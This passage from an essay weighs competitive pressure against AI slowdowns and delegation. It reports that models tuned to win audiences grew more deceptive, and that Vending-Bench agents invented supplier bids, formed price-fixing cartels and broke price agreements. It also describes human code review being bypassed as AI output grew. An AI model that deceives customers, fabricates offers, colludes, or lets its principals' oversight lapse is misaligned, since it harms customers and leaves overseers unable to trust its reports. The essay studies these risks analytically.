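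Agreement was widest on admitting evaluators to AI companies, the step that slows development least. Their presence is not itself a slowdown, but it could make a later promise to slow down easier to check, which matters a great deal if the main obstacle is mistrust. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to a slowdown, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that people should judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they run on time and do not crash. Judging them this way would lower a racer's gains in the payoff tables.

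Trump did back a voluntary accord, which six technology companies signed in September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies accepted deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. They will set up internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

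In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a certain standard. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He gave no initial figure or starting date, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the idea.

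In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress to pass a law extending his company's 14-day wait to every leading developer and lengthening it to between 60 and 90 days. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. His own estimate of the lead over China leaves little room for long waits. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by its full length and Chinese developers did not wait, two waits would use up a six-month lead and four would use up nearly all of a twelve-month one. The delay would be shorter if developers spent the waiting time on work they had to do anyway.

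Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, replied that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it. He also thought that rules only rich companies could afford to follow would let those companies shut out newcomers. Carlsmith has similar doubts about any authority that limits competition.

Amodei also believes that competition can reward restraint, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, caution attracts staff and customers, and a company loses less by pausing than the payoff tables assume. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds this plausible but sees a problem with the strategy as a whole.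 Anthropic has to stay near the front to have influence, and racing to stay there gives others a reason to race. The critic also worries that applicants may praise whatever practice they think will get them hired, giving rival companies a false impression of what attracts staff.

### Language models tuned to win an audience

The pauses are mainly evidence about whether principals who wait lose their share. Evidence on the other claim, that competition changes the values being acted on, comes from laboratory experiments. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to do better in three simulated contests: selling products, winning votes and attracting attention on social media. The models did better in the contests but behaved worse.

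| Contest | Gain in success | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models did this even though El and Zou had explicitly told them to stay truthful. So a principal can sincerely ask for honesty and still get a less honest AI by keeping whichever version the audience responds to best. This is the delegation mechanism described earlier.

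This matters to Walter if he pauses his use of the AI. If competing involves continually tuning the AI for success, the AI he returns to may no longer report honestly on what it has been doing, and he will rely on those reports to make his decision.

The percentages are increases relative to the models' earlier rates. A 14% rise would take deceptive sales pitches from, for example, 5 in 100 to 5.7 in 100, while a 188.6% rise means that disinformation nearly tripled. The audiences were also simulated, whereas real customers can complain, sue or go elsewhere.

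The experiment also does not measure how badly an honest competitor would do over time. If a dishonest firm gained the 6.3% sales advantage only once, an honest firm that started level with it would still have about 48.5% of their joint sales. If the dishonest firm's sales grew 6.3% faster every year, the honest firm would have about 23% after 20 years. Reputation could also turn the advantage into a loss. Telling these cases apart would require an experiment in which the same customers deal with the same sellers many times.

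### Agents told to make as much money as possible

Vending-Bench, a longer simulation by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 to run a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model deals with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and its score is the money it has at the end. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model's instruction begins "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance".

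In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs of a vending test, against just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Futurism reported. By the summer Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to $11,182, partly by inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can send one another email, goods and money. Three models entered the round of 24 July. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The article attributes the $11,182 to the competition, but TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, says it was Opus 5's average when playing alone. TechFeed reports that in the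 Arena round Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third with about $3,200.

This result is weak evidence of a multipolar trap, even though the player that broke the agreement won. It was one round, Sol won by about 6%, and it might have won without undercutting anyone. The failed agreement was also a cartel that, if it had held, would have benefited the sellers at their customers' expense. People who want AI companies to agree on a slower pace face the same ambiguity, because an agreement that gives everyone time to think may also protect the companies that made it.

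In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. In Andon Labs's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In Arena, where it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start any collusion. Andon Labs had found that Opus 4.8 largely dropped such tactics, so they do not increase with every new release, and developers may have some control over them.

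No one in these simulations pauses. Every agent has the same goal, and the instruction to do whatever it takes removes most of the scruples that might have slowed one of them down. The results show how a capable agent may behave for a principal like Gail, but not what Walter would lose by giving a different instruction.

A closer test would be easy to design. One agent in each group could buy nothing for the first month, another could wait a day for approval of every large purchase, and a third could follow rules against deception. After many rounds, with the instructions rotated among the models, comparing the balances would show how much money each kind of restraint costs. A pause in using resources would be harder to test, because money is the only thing worth having in this game, so an agent with no final goal would play the same way as one that wanted to be rich.

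### When human review is the slow step

Pausing for approval does have drawbacks in real companies. Programmers usually submit each change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change goes in. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues (2026) followed one company that had introduced what they call a 2x mandate. AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

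The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. People reviewed about 211 of them, up from 89, but the number that went through with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Review did not get faster. After the mandate, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to acceptance, and received about 9% more human comments. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human review.

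The company's managers did roughly what Critch's boards do. The pressure to review less came from the amount of work waiting for a person, and there is no sign that the AI resisted review or pushed for less of it. Walter would face the same pressure if his AI brought him every plot of land to review.

Still, this is a single company, and one that had committed to going faster. He and colleagues did not compare it with a rival that had a human review every change, so we cannot tell from their figures whether such a rival would have lost business. A fall in human review also matters much less if the changes that skipped it were trivial. Walter could ask to see only the decisions that are hard to reverse and let his AI settle the rest. He would then depend on the AI to judge which decisions are hard to reverse, when he does not yet know what he wants to keep.
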